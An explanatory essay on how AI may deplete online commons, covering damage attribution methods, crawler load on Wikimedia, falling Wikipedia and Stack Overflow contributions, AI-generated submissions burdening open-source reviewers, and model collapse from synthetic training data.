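Callahan and Mankin estimate the losses that individual fossil fuel companies have caused through extreme heat. They start with the Carbon Majors database, which uses public production records to estimate each company's emissions, including those from the fuel its customers burn. They then use a simplified climate model to calculate global temperatures with all emissions and again without one company's carbon dioxide and methane. They run the model more than 1,000 times to account for uncertainty about how the climate responds.

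Next they convert the difference in global temperature into a change in the five hottest days of the year in each region, using patterns from 80 larger climate simulations. Finally, they apply a damage function that relates extreme heat to economic growth, and attribute the difference in losses between the two worlds to the company.

Chevron's emissions caused an estimated warming of about 0.025°C, out of a total of more than 1°C by 2020, and an estimated $1.98 trillion in losses worldwide between 1991 and 2020, with a 90% range of $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion. For all 111 companies in the study, estimated losses are $28 trillion, with a range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion.

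Leaving out one company at a time works well for emissions because losses rise almost in proportion to them. The separate estimates for the five largest emitters sum to $9.4 trillion, close to the $9 trillion that Callahan and Mankin estimate for the five together. For a website or grid near capacity, the separate estimates could sum to several times the real loss, or to zero.

Estimates for single events are less certain, so a long record of accumulated harm can support a firmer claim than one incident. Chevron's estimated contribution to losses from the 2012 heat in the United States is $28.8 billion, with a range of $4 billion to $61 billion. For the 2010 heatwave in Russia, the estimate is $2.8 billion, with a range from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion.

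The losses attributed to a company also depend on the starting date. A company responsible for 5% of global emissions would have caused $4.2 trillion in losses counting from 1850, $3.3 trillion from 1977, the date of ExxonMobil's first reported successful projection of global warming, and $2.5 trillion from 1990, when a scientific consensus on climate change was forming. Callahan and Mankin leave this choice to lawyers and courts. Someone assessing crawlers would face a similar choice, perhaps between the first crawl and the first complaint the company received.

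Callahan and Mankin's counterfactual is open to challenge because it holds the rest of the oil trade constant, so nobody produces more oil to replace Chevron's. In reality, some rival probably would have. Their estimate of the harm caused by Chevron's emissions may therefore be larger than the harm that would have been avoided if Chevron had not existed. AI companies could make the same objection. If one of them closed its chatbot, many users would switch to another, and the load on shared systems might hardly fall.

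The estimates also omit the benefits of fossil fuels, which Callahan and Mankin say courts may need to weigh against the harm. They cover only heat. According to Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors*, people in western North Carolina, where Hurricane Helene did more than $50 billion of damage, could not readily use the method.

A credible estimate of a company's share may not be enough to win in court. In 2018, a judge dismissed New York's case against five oil companies on the grounds that judges should not make climate policy. Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025) reported that only a small fraction of climate lawsuits worldwide had succeeded, and that none had resulted in liability damages.

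### Dividing one loss among three firms

Suppose three firms draw 60, 30 and 30 units from a system that fails when total use exceeds 100, and the failure costs $12 million. Under "but for" causation, a common legal test, a defendant caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the defendant's actions. Total use is 120, but it would be 60 without the largest firm and 90 without one of the smaller firms, so each firm is a cause of the entire loss. If each had to pay for all of it, they would pay $36 million in total.

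The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives shares that add up to the loss. To calculate it, an analyst supposes that the firms arrive one at a time, charges the loss to the firm whose arrival takes total use above 100, and averages the charges over all six possible orders. No two firms together exceed 100, so the last to arrive always triggers the failure. Each firm comes last in two of the six orders and therefore owes a third of the loss, or $4 million. Allocation by use instead charges the largest firm half the loss, or $6 million, and the others a quarter each, or $3 million.

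The system's capacity affects these answers even if the firms' use stays the same:

| System fails above | "But for" causes | Shapley shares | Shares by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | All three firms | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 80 units | Only the largest firm | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 50 units | None | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |

With a limit of 50, the system would still fail if any one firm withdrew, so each of the three can say, like Parfit's two shooters, that the harm would have happened without it. The Shapley value still divides the whole loss among them because it also counts the loss a firm adds when some of the others have not yet joined.

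Choosing a rule is partly a moral decision. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, contributors who always add the same harm get equal shares, a contributor who never adds any harm gets no share, and the shares of two separate losses can be added together. Firms could still dispute the result, even though these conditions sound neutral. With a limit of 100, the two small firms could object that they get the same share as a firm that used twice as many units. The large firm could reply that their use was just as necessary for the failure. Someone has to decide whether it is fairer to assign shares by how much each firm used or by the role its use played in causing the harm.

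The rules also differ in whether they reward merging. If the large firm were two separate firms of 30 units each, all four firms would be necessary for the failure and each would owe a quarter. The two halves would owe $6 million in total, which they could reduce to $4 million by merging. Allocation by use gives them no such incentive, because their combined share would be the same either way.

A fair way to divide a bill among firms can still be a bad guide to what each firm should do. Parfit gives the example of a hundred trapped miners whom four people can save by standing on a platform. A fifth person could join them or save ten other people elsewhere. If the fifth person joins, an equal split would give them credit for saving twenty lives, even though the other four would have saved all the miners without them. Kagan rejects equal shares as a guide to action on similar grounds.

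The three firms have the opposite problem, because each one's share understates the effect of its decision. Suppose each gains $5 million from its use and pays a Shapley share of $4 million. All three would carry on, and after the $12 million loss they would be $3 million better off in total. If any one of them stopped, nothing would fail and the other two would keep $10 million between them.

### When nobody can identify the source

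Courts have sometimes divided liability without knowing which company caused a particular injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff's mother had taken DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage that caused cancer in some of the users' daughters years later. About 200 companies had made DES, and the plaintiff could not identify which one had supplied her mother. The Supreme Court of California let her sue manufacturers that together accounted for a substantial share of the market. Each would be liable in proportion to its share, unless it proved it could not have made the drug her mother took.

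Market-share liability relies on averages. If several companies sold an identical drug and one of them sold 20% of it, that company probably caused about 20% of the injuries. Over many cases it would pay roughly the right amount, although in most of them it would be paying for injuries caused by another company's product.

That reasoning applies poorly to AI, because AI products differ in how much strain they put on shared systems. A company with 20% of chatbot users might send 60% of the crawler traffic to a website, and it would then pay a third as much under allocation by market share as under allocation by use. It is also unclear whether to measure the market by users, revenue or words generated, and there may be no sales figures for models that anyone can download and run.

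The missing information also differs. In *Sindell*, the plaintiff did not know whose drug her mother had taken. When three firms overload a system, everyone may know exactly what each firm did and still disagree about how to divide the loss. Callahan and Mankin note that some jurisdictions have limited the use of market-share liability, and that courts may be reluctant to accept it in place of the "but for" test.

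### The records an investigator would need

Oil companies publish production figures, and standard factors convert fuel quantities into carbon dioxide emissions. Outsiders usually have no equivalent record for AI. They would need to know how much activity each company's products generated, what part of that activity reached the damaged system, and how close the system was to its limit at the time.

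A website's owner can start with the site's log of requests. Crawlers usually send a short label identifying themselves, but their operators choose the label and can imitate an ordinary browser. The owner can also compare a request's network address with the lists of crawler addresses that some companies publish, although this won't identify a crawler that uses rented home connections. Suppose three companies account for 40%, 20% and 10% of crawler requests, and the other 30% can't be traced to anyone. The largest company's true share could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The smallest company's could be as high as 40%, so it might have sent as many requests as the largest.

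Model provenance, meaning which model produced a piece of text, is often harder to establish. People edit what a chatbot writes, combine the output of several models, or use modified copies of models they have downloaded. Curl's reviewers often could not tell whether a report involved AI, let alone which company's model it came from.

AI companies could sometimes help by searching their usage logs for the conversations that produced a report or an article. But those logs contain private information, and companies rarely open them to outsiders. One company's logs also wouldn't be enough for a Shapley calculation, which requires data on every contributor's use and on the system's capacity.

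A website owner can estimate the combined effect of crawlers without any company's cooperation by blocking known crawlers in randomly chosen weeks and comparing server load in those weeks with load in other weeks. Load is a better measure than outages, which are too rare for the owner of one site to learn much from in a year. The comparison would miss any crawlers that evaded the block, so it would probably underestimate the total effect. The owner could estimate one company's effect by blocking only that company's crawler, but the result would depend on which other crawlers were running at the time.

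## Is AI depleting the online commons?

AI can deplete an online commons in three ways. Crawlers overload its servers, chatbots draw away visitors and contributors, and machine-written submissions use up reviewers' time. These problems do not always occur together. Wikipedia's servers can get busier while fewer people read it, and a software project can exhaust its reviewers while its code improves.

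### Load on servers

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, also runs Wikimedia Commons, a library of 144 million free images, videos and other files. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that multimedia downloads were using 50% more bandwidth than in January 2024, mostly because automated programs were collecting images for AI models.

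A page view from a bot also tends to cost more than one from a person. In *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, Petrillo and Müller explain that the foundation has two main data centres and five caching centres, which keep copies of popular pages close to readers. A caching centre can usually answer a person's request with its stored copy. A crawler requests every page it can find, including ones that hardly anyone opens, so the caching centre often has no copy and passes the request to a main data centre. Bots account for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. Per page view, they generate about 3.4 times as much of that traffic as people do, although the comparison is rough because bots also fetch data in ways that page views do not count.

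Neither percentage isolates AI's contribution. Search engines and researchers were crawling Wikipedia long before chatbots existed, and presumably still account for some of the bot traffic. The 50% rise in bandwidth comes closer to measuring a change, but as with curl's bug reports, some of the growth might have happened without AI.

Bandwidth use is also a pressure rather than a loss, and the losses so far are mainly in staff time. Datta's *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (2026) lists the foundation's targets for the year, which include halving the time its site engineers spend fighting scrapers and keeping enough spare capacity to serve popular media to people without major incidents. AI agents may also have contributed to at least one outage. In October 2026 the foundation attributed millions of automated requests to OpenAI's agents, including hundreds of thousands to the query service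 for Wikidata, its database of facts. According to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026), the foundation thinks this activity may have been one cause of that service's partial failure in May. This links a loss to a particular company, but the company's share of it is unknown.

Smaller sites have less protection from AI crawlers. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) describes open-source projects struggling under aggressive crawlers. Few such projects have anything like Wikimedia's network of caches.

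The foundation's main remedy is to keep its content free but sell heavy users a faster and more reliable feed, including a downloadable copy of Wikipedia that it refreshes every hour. A company with that copy has little reason to crawl the site. Wikimedia Enterprise's January announcement, *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026), named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers, alongside Google and several smaller firms. It did not give prices, so outsiders can't tell whether the fees cover the cost of the load.

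*Mining the commons* notes that one can read these deals as cost recovery or as enclosure, the fencing-off of a shared resource for private gain. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026) argues that England lost its common lands because wealthy landowners took them into private ownership between roughly 1600 and 1800, not because of overuse, as the phrase "tragedy of the commons" suggests. The comparison with Wikipedia is imperfect, because anyone can still read and copy the site after Microsoft has paid for a feed, while enclosure shut out the villagers who grazed animals on the land. Williams's argument fits better if AI products draw away the readers whose visits used to sustain the site.

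### Fewer visitors

Wikipedia recruits its editors and donors from its readers. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation estimates that 5 billion people see Wikipedia's content, including in search results and chatbots, and that 1.5 billion read it on the foundation's own sites each month. About 7.7 million donate and 273,000 edit, which is roughly one editor for every 5,500 readers. At that ratio, a lasting 8% fall in readership would eventually mean about 22,000 fewer editors. That is probably an overestimate, because people who stop visiting once a search engine gives them simple facts, such as a date of birth, were less likely than average to become editors.

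FlowingData (2025) quotes Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation, who said that human page views on Wikipedia had fallen by roughly 8% compared with the same months of 2024 and blamed generative AI and social media. The foundation had recounted its traffic before he gave this figure. After unusually high traffic in May 2025, mostly from Brazil, it revised its methods and found that some visits it had counted as human came from bots built to evade detection. If the 2024 figures still include bots that the new methods would catch, the real fall in human readership is smaller than 8%.

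*What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a University of Washington finding that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, cut search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%. Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure. The foundation says nearly 90% of its visitors have historically come through Google, so a 5% cut would remove between 4% and 5% of visits. That loss could explain a good part of the decline, but perhaps not all of it.

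Some of the decline began before ChatGPT. In *Wikipedia at 25*, Henner (2026), a former chair of the foundation's board, calculates that annual page views across its projects fell by 9% between 2016 and 2025, from 194 billion to 177 billion. New registrations fell by 36%, from 317,000 a month to 202,000. Henner traces the decline in registrations to 2016, six years before ChatGPT's release, and suspects that younger people prefer scrolling through short posts and videos to reading articles. Henner argues that AI has sped up the decline but did not cause it.

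Henner also points out that the number of internet users grew by 83% over the same period, and that Wikimedia would have 355 billion views a year if its views had grown as fast. That baseline is demanding because many of the new users speak languages in which Wikipedia is still small, such as Hindi, with 160,000 articles for 600 million speakers. They might have read Wikipedia less than earlier users did even without AI or social media.

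The encyclopedia itself has grown. Edits rose by 37% between 2016 and 2025, and the number of articles and the quality of the best ones also rose. In the terms used earlier for fisheries, the stock is in good condition, but the flow of new contributors is weakening. That flow can weaken for years before readers notice.

### Comparing exposed articles with less exposed ones

Totals like these combine the effects of AI with those of every other change in the past few years. Researchers can try to separate them with a method called difference-in-differences. They take one group that an event should affect and another that it should not, measure how much each changes, and subtract the second change from the first. Suppose monthly views of the exposed articles fall from 100,000 to 95,000 while views of the others rise from 80,000 to 90,000. The estimated effect is −5,000 − 10,000, or −15,000 views.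 The exposed articles lost 5,000 views and are presumed to have missed out on another 10,000 in growth.

Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, applied the method to popular English articles created since 2020. They had GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, write an encyclopedia entry for each title, and scored how closely its text resembled the real article. They classed articles scoring above the median as similar, reasoning that ChatGPT could replace them more easily. They then compared the year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the year after.

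Among articles up to six months old, similar articles received about 29,000 fewer views a month than they would have if they had followed the same trend as dissimilar ones (95% confidence interval about 15,500 to 42,500). They also received about 6.9 fewer edits a month, but the interval runs from 14.2 fewer to 0.4 more, so the effect on editing may be zero. For articles older than ten months, the effect on edits was not significant.

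Views and edits of the similar articles hardly changed. The gap opened mostly because views and edits of dissimilar articles rose. The gap represents a loss only if similar articles would have seen the same rise without the release, which is the method's "parallel trends" assumption. The two groups did move together before the release. But the main estimate covers only young articles, so the articles in the second year are mostly different from those in the first. A run of big news stories absent from GPT-3.5's training data could by itself have increased views and edits in the dissimilar group.

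The method also assumes that ChatGPT left the comparison group alone. If it didn't, the estimate gives only the difference between the two effects, and the same 29,000 could mean very different things:

| Effect on dissimilar articles | Effect on similar articles | Average effect, with groups of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| None | −29,000 | −14,500 |
| −10,000 | −39,000 | −24,500 |
| +15,000 | −14,000 | +500 |

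In the middle row, ChatGPT takes readers from both groups, so the study understates the damage. In the bottom row, readers mostly move from one kind of article to another, and Wikipedia loses nothing overall. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their design would miss effects on the comparison group. They also cite an earlier analysis that found no significant drop in Wikipedia's total activity after ChatGPT's release. That finding is compatible with any row in which the average effect is small.

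### The fall of Stack Overflow

The evidence is much stronger for Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. A general drift away from online forums should have affected those too, so it can't easily explain the gap. If ChatGPT also drew some questions away from the comparison platforms, the true effect was larger.

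Later work covers a longer period but has no comparison group. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the period before an event and extends it as the baseline. By late 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions about 30 programming languages was about 80% below the level projected from the two years before the release. The method allows for a decline that was already under way, but only if it would have continued at the same pace. It also counts anything else that made programmers leave after 2022 as an effect of AI, and a two-year trend is a weak guide to the following three years.

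Some of the details point to AI. The languages with the most existing questions, which gave models the most material to learn from, tended to lose more, although the number of earlier questions explains only about 23% of the variation between languages. Han and colleagues repeated their topic analysis on data from 2019 to 2022 and found no similar shift away from common subjects. They also note that Reddit, where people go more for company and conversation, has not had a comparable decline.

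The people who answer questions matter as much as those who ask. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) grouped users by their posts in the year before ChatGPT's release. Habitual askers had posted at least ten times, with questions making up 80% or more of their posts, and habitual answerers had the reverse pattern. After the release, habitual answerers posted fewer answers. Habitual askers posted fewer questions and, on average, more answers. Their answers also came to resemble GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions.

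The average rose partly because habitual askers who seldom answered questions had stopped answering altogether, so it is misleading as evidence of a new supply of contributors. Of the habitual askers, 7,308 had answered at least one question in the year before the release, and only 3,413 did so in the year after. Some would have stopped even without ChatGPT, since Kim and colleagues chose users who had been active in the first year. The share of this group's answers that the person asking marked as accepted fell by about 2 percentage points at the release, while the share for habitual answerers rose by about as much. The data end in November 2023, so these users had much weaker models than today's.

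### What happens when a site bans AI answers

Chatbots can take questions away from a site and can also fill it with unwanted answers. Ma, He and colleagues (2026) studied the second possibility in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects from mathematics to cookery, and 18 of its communities banned AI-generated answers between ChatGPT's release and April 2023. The researchers matched them with communities that had no ban and compared changes week by week.

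After a ban, the number of questions rose by 13% on average, the number of answers per question did not change, and the share of questions with an accepted answer within the usual time fell by 3.3%. The increase and the decrease appeared only in communities outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Questions increased where AI was less reliable and where people valued contact with each other, and answers slowed where AI was good at the subject.

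AI answers on the network seem to have put off people who wanted a human reply, but they helped others get a usable answer sooner. The 13% may overstate the whole network's gain. If some people took their questions to a community with a ban instead of one without, the estimate counts each of them twice, as a gain for the first group and a loss for the second. For programming, Ma and colleagues cite a contrary result from Wang and Zheng (2024), who found that both questions and answers declined after a ban in communities dominated by Stack Overflow.

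### Are fewer easy questions a loss?

Most of the questions Stack Overflow lost were easy ones. Han and colleagues used a language model, which they had checked against human ratings, to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about Python, the most common language on the site. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%.

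These are shares of a much smaller total. If the 80% fall applies to Python, then for every 100 questions expected without ChatGPT, people now ask only 20. Basic questions fall from about 33 to 1, and advanced ones from about 15 to 11. On this rough calculation, advanced questions make up a larger share than before, but their number has fallen by around a quarter.

Much of this decline is probably no loss. Another question about how to reverse a list adds little to an archive that already holds the answer, and the person asking now gets a reply in seconds. The old answers are also still available, and the fall in easy questions came almost entirely in subjects the site had already covered heavily.

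Losing easy questions may harm the commons because they did more than get answers. Beginners learned to take part by asking and answering them, and Han and colleagues worry that newcomers are losing this way to start. Every new tool also prompts simple questions at first, and the replies become its public documentation. When people ask a chatbot instead, Kim and colleagues point out, no one else checks the answer or can search for it later.

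Kallel and El Louadi discuss a model by the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) that describes this process. When someone works through a problem, the effort gives them an answer and, as a by-product, adds a little to what everyone knows. AI supplies the answer without the by-product. In a simplified version by Kallel and El Louadi, general knowledge *G* changes from one period to the next according to

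*G*(next) = (1 − δ)*G* + λ*e*,

where *e* is people's average effort, λ is how much each unit of effort adds to the public stock, and δ is the fraction of the stock that goes out of date. If effort stays constant, the stock settles at λ*e*/δ, so an 80% cut in effort eventually means an 80% smaller stock.

The decline can take a long time. If 5% of the stock goes out of date each year and contributions suddenly fall by 80%, the stock is only about 11% smaller after three years. The 5% is illustrative, but the example shows why a forum could lose most of its new questions before its archive became noticeably less useful. The archive's usefulness today is therefore a poor guide to whether the loss of contributions matters.

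The outcome depends on how far people cut their effort when AI improves, and Kallel and El Louadi stress that nobody has measured this. People may spend the time they save on harder problems and publish what they learn. They may also move their discussions to private chats and company wikis, where the knowledge still exists but the public can't see it. Counting posts on one platform doesn't show which of these is happening. Moving a discussion into a private chat is still a loss for the public commons, even if society as a whole knows just as much.

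### The time of reviewers

Open-source software has a different problem, which is that projects receive too many contributions. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, argue that AI has created a tragedy of the commons in which the shared resource is reviewers' time. Contributors get the credit or reward for each submission, while reviewers have to check it. In one online discussion the researchers collected, a team reported receiving 30 proposed code changes a day for six reviewers. The researchers searched for discussions in which developers used the phrase "AI slop", so their data illustrate the complaint well but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

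Curl's experience since it stopped paying for reports in January 2026 complicates the argument. According to Baltes and colleagues, Daniel Stenberg said by October that invented flaws had largely disappeared. The reports were now mostly accurate, but there were still a great many, often repetitive and hundreds of lines long. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from ending the payments, since the models also improved over the same months.

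Stenberg does not call these newer reports slop, because the flaws they describe are real. Baltes and colleagues reply that the padding is slop even when the finding is true. A short report with a working test would help curl just as much and take less of its reviewers' time.

Duplicate reports are a clearer waste. Different people ran the same AI tools and reported the same bugs to the security mailing list for Linux, the operating system kernel that runs most servers. Senders cannot see whether someone else has already reported a bug. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". The first report of a bug is useful, but the tenth adds nothing and takes time to recognise as a duplicate.

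The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had kept going for generations, and drew eight design principles from them. Baltes and colleagues adapt these to software:

| Ostrom's principle | Proposal for a software project |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Require evidence, such as a test that reproduces the bug, before anyone reviews a submission |
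| Rules that fit local conditions | Ask for more evidence when a change is risky or reviewers are short of time |
| Collective choice | Let contributors and reviewers write the rules together |
| Monitoring | Show reviewers the evidence beside the code, and check automatically that the tests catch the error |
| Graduated sanctions | Return incomplete work first; limit or remove the rights of repeat offenders |
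| Conflict resolution | Let reviewers ask for an explanation, and let contributors appeal |
| Recognised right to organise | Have hosting platforms and employers back the project's own rules |
| Nested governance | Take causes outside the project to toolmakers, employers and teachers |

Requiring a test that reproduces the bug looks the most promising of these. It moves work back to the sender, a computer can do much of the checking, and nobody has to find out whether AI wrote the report, which matters because nobody can verify what contributors disclose about their use of AI. It would do less about duplicates, since ten people can each send a valid test for the same bug. Baltes and colleagues suggest that AI could group such reports, provided a person can check the result quickly.

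Sanctions are harder to carry over to open-source projects, where a banned contributor can open a new account, than to a fishing village, where villagers know each other and someone who loses the right to fish can't return under another name. Making it difficult to open new accounts would also turn away the newcomers a project needs as future reviewers. The proposals have not been tested together, and Baltes and colleagues ask projects that adopt them to record review time, rework and defects before and after.

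Science has a similar bottleneck. Williams describes the scientific literature as a commons, with peer review deciding what enters it. Each paper needs several expert readers, but careers reward writing papers far more than reviewing them. In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 edition of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had 1,665 submissions. Its programme committee reported about 800 for the two previous editions, so the number had at least doubled. We can't tell from the count how many of the papers would not exist without AI, or how many are good. If most are good, the field is gaining results faster than it can check them, as curl did with its bugs.

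Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes that authors earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others. The proposal is for a journal run by and for AI research agents, whose human or corporate operators would hold the review credits, but the arithmetic is the same for people. If every paper needs three reviews, a group that submits five papers must complete fifteen. This would tie the supply of reviewing to the demand for it, which neither curl nor STOC can do now. Törnberg warns that the scheme could also produce careless reviews and deals between friends, and suggests reviewing the reviews, which would take up some of the time the scheme is meant to save.

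## Is AI-generated text degrading training data?

Developers train language models mainly on text from the public web, including Wikipedia and Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites. As machine-written text spreads there, new models learn partly from the output of older ones. This can cause model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy. The risk to real models depends on how developers mix human and machine-written text, and on how much human text they can still collect.

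### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The simplest case of model collapse involves a bell curve rather than a language model. Suppose you draw 100 numbers from the curve and fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. You then draw 100 new numbers from the fitted curve, fit again, and repeat.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. A sample always lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is slightly too small on average. With *n* numbers, its expected value is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the previous curve's variance. For 100 numbers, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation, and after 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

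Most runs end up narrower than the average, because a few runs with a large variance pull the average up. The median run keeps about 13% of its original variance. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, the usual correction, keeps the expected variance constant, but the median run still falls to about 36%. It falls because random changes multiply, so a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that single runs matter more than averages, since a developer can't feasibly repeat the process many times, and finds that diversity eventually vanishes with probability one.

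Rare cases disappear first. If the centre of a normal distribution stays fixed while its variance falls to 37% of the original, the share of values more than one original standard deviation from the centre falls from 32% to 10%. The share more than three away falls from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million. Words can be lost permanently. A sample of 100 sentences has a 90% chance of missing a word that occurs in one sentence in a thousand, and a model based only on word counts from that sample would never produce the missing word again.

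Sampling is the only source of error in this example. According to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), errors in language models can also arise because the model is unable to represent the true pattern or because training does not find the best version of the model.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

A 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues brought model collapse to wide attention. They trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text and then trained each new version on the previous version's output. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) re-examines a 2023 version of that work. The model's error on real text rose at first, then settled between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's. Later versions mostly produced text to which the first model would have assigned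 a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced.

Whether a model has collapsed depends on the definition of collapse, and Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round of training and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, but another group disagreed because it had stopped rising.

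In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) questioned another assumption in the set-up, that each round's output replaces all earlier data. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Error on stories like the originals rose when each round's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to the earlier data.

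They also proved that the error of linear models, which fit a straight-line relationship, stays limited if each new batch is added to the earlier data. When the *i*th batch arrives, it makes up 1/*i* of the data, so its random error shifts the fit by 1/*i* as much as it would alone and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, however many rounds follow. If each batch instead replaces the last, every round adds as much squared error as the first, and the total keeps growing.

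The limit is reassuring only if the comparison is with the first model. For large batches of equal size, the errors after 100 rounds are roughly:

| Training data in the last round | Error, relative to a model fitted to one real batch |
|---|---|
| One batch from the previous model | 100 |
| 100 batches, all from the previous model | 5.2 |
| One real batch and 99 synthetic ones | 1.6 |
| 100 real batches | 0.01 |

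Keeping the real batch prevents the error from growing without limit, but the 99 synthetic batches add nothing useful. Another 99 real batches would have cut the error a hundredfold. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise reports that a model trained on accumulated data can be worse than one trained only on real data.

Later theoretical work has narrowed the conditions for collapse but has not settled when it occurs. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that maximum likelihood estimation can avoid collapse even as the share of real data in an accumulating data set approaches zero, provided some standard assumptions hold and samples are large enough. Without those assumptions, collapse can be arbitrarily fast, although the paper shows this only with artificial examples. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a contrary result by Dohmatob and colleagues, in which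 mixing real and synthetic data does not prevent collapse.

The real web is closer to accumulating data than to replacing it. Archives keep old pages, and Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore consider the most catastrophic predictions unrealistic, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously. The accumulation experiments support that concern. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues let data accumulate while training a face-generating model, its images still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

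### Filtering, checking and deliberate synthetic data

Developers filter web text before training on it, usually for language and signs of poor quality. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tests such filters on Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of computer-generated nonsense. Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, had captured 53 of the maze's pages, and FineWeb, a public training set, draws on that archive. The study's reconstruction of FineWeb's filters removed 97% of archived maze pages, but one page reached the real data set. The language filter had rated that page as English with 98.5% confidence. Fluent text from a modern chatbot would presumably be harder to catch. Filtering can also do damage, since *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that biased selection speeds up the loss of variety.

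Synthetic data is much safer when something other than the model can check it. For example, developers can test generated programs and keep only those that pass. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), training on synthetic data can restore the usual gains from larger data sets when such a check is available. However, most remedies assume that developers control the training loop, know which model wrote the text, or have labels showing what is correct, and none of these assumptions holds for an anonymous web page.

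Developers also make synthetic text on purpose. Microsoft relied heavily on it to train Phi-4, released in 2024. GPT-4o wrote much of that text, yet Phi-4 outscored it on science and mathematics questions. Such text could improve scores by leaking test questions into training. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) checked for this in web text that models had rewritten into formats such as tutorials, and found that at most 0.057% of the rewritten documents shared ten consecutive words with a test question. The risk therefore comes from machine-written text that nobody selected or checked, rather than from machine-written text in general.

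### How much of the web is machine-written?

Estimates of how much text is AI-written depend on detectors, which wrongly flag some human text and miss some AI text. False positives matter most when AI text is rare. If 200 of 10,000 pages are AI-written, a detector that catches 90% of AI pages but also flags 5% of human ones will flag 180 AI pages and 490 human pages. The apparent AI share is then 6.7%, more than three times the true 2%, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged pages are human-written. If the true share were 40%, the same detector would flag 39% of pages.

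A researcher who knows both error rates can correct the estimate:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

Here that gives (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 2%. But the estimate would be 3.1% if the researcher believed the false-positive rate was 4%, and 0.8% if they believed it was 6%.

The most thorough estimate, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), applies this idea to 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl. It measures false positives on pages from before 2022, which almost certainly contain little AI text. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, reports the share of sampled English pages that were flagged, without correcting for false positives. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) classifies whole websites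 by combining scores from 15 pages of each. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers only newly published sites.

| Study | What it counts | AI share | Detector error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24%, corrected | Flags 4.5% of human pages in English and 28.5% of bilingual ones; misses about 28% of AI text in English and 64% in other languages |
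| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% | Flags about 1% of human pages |
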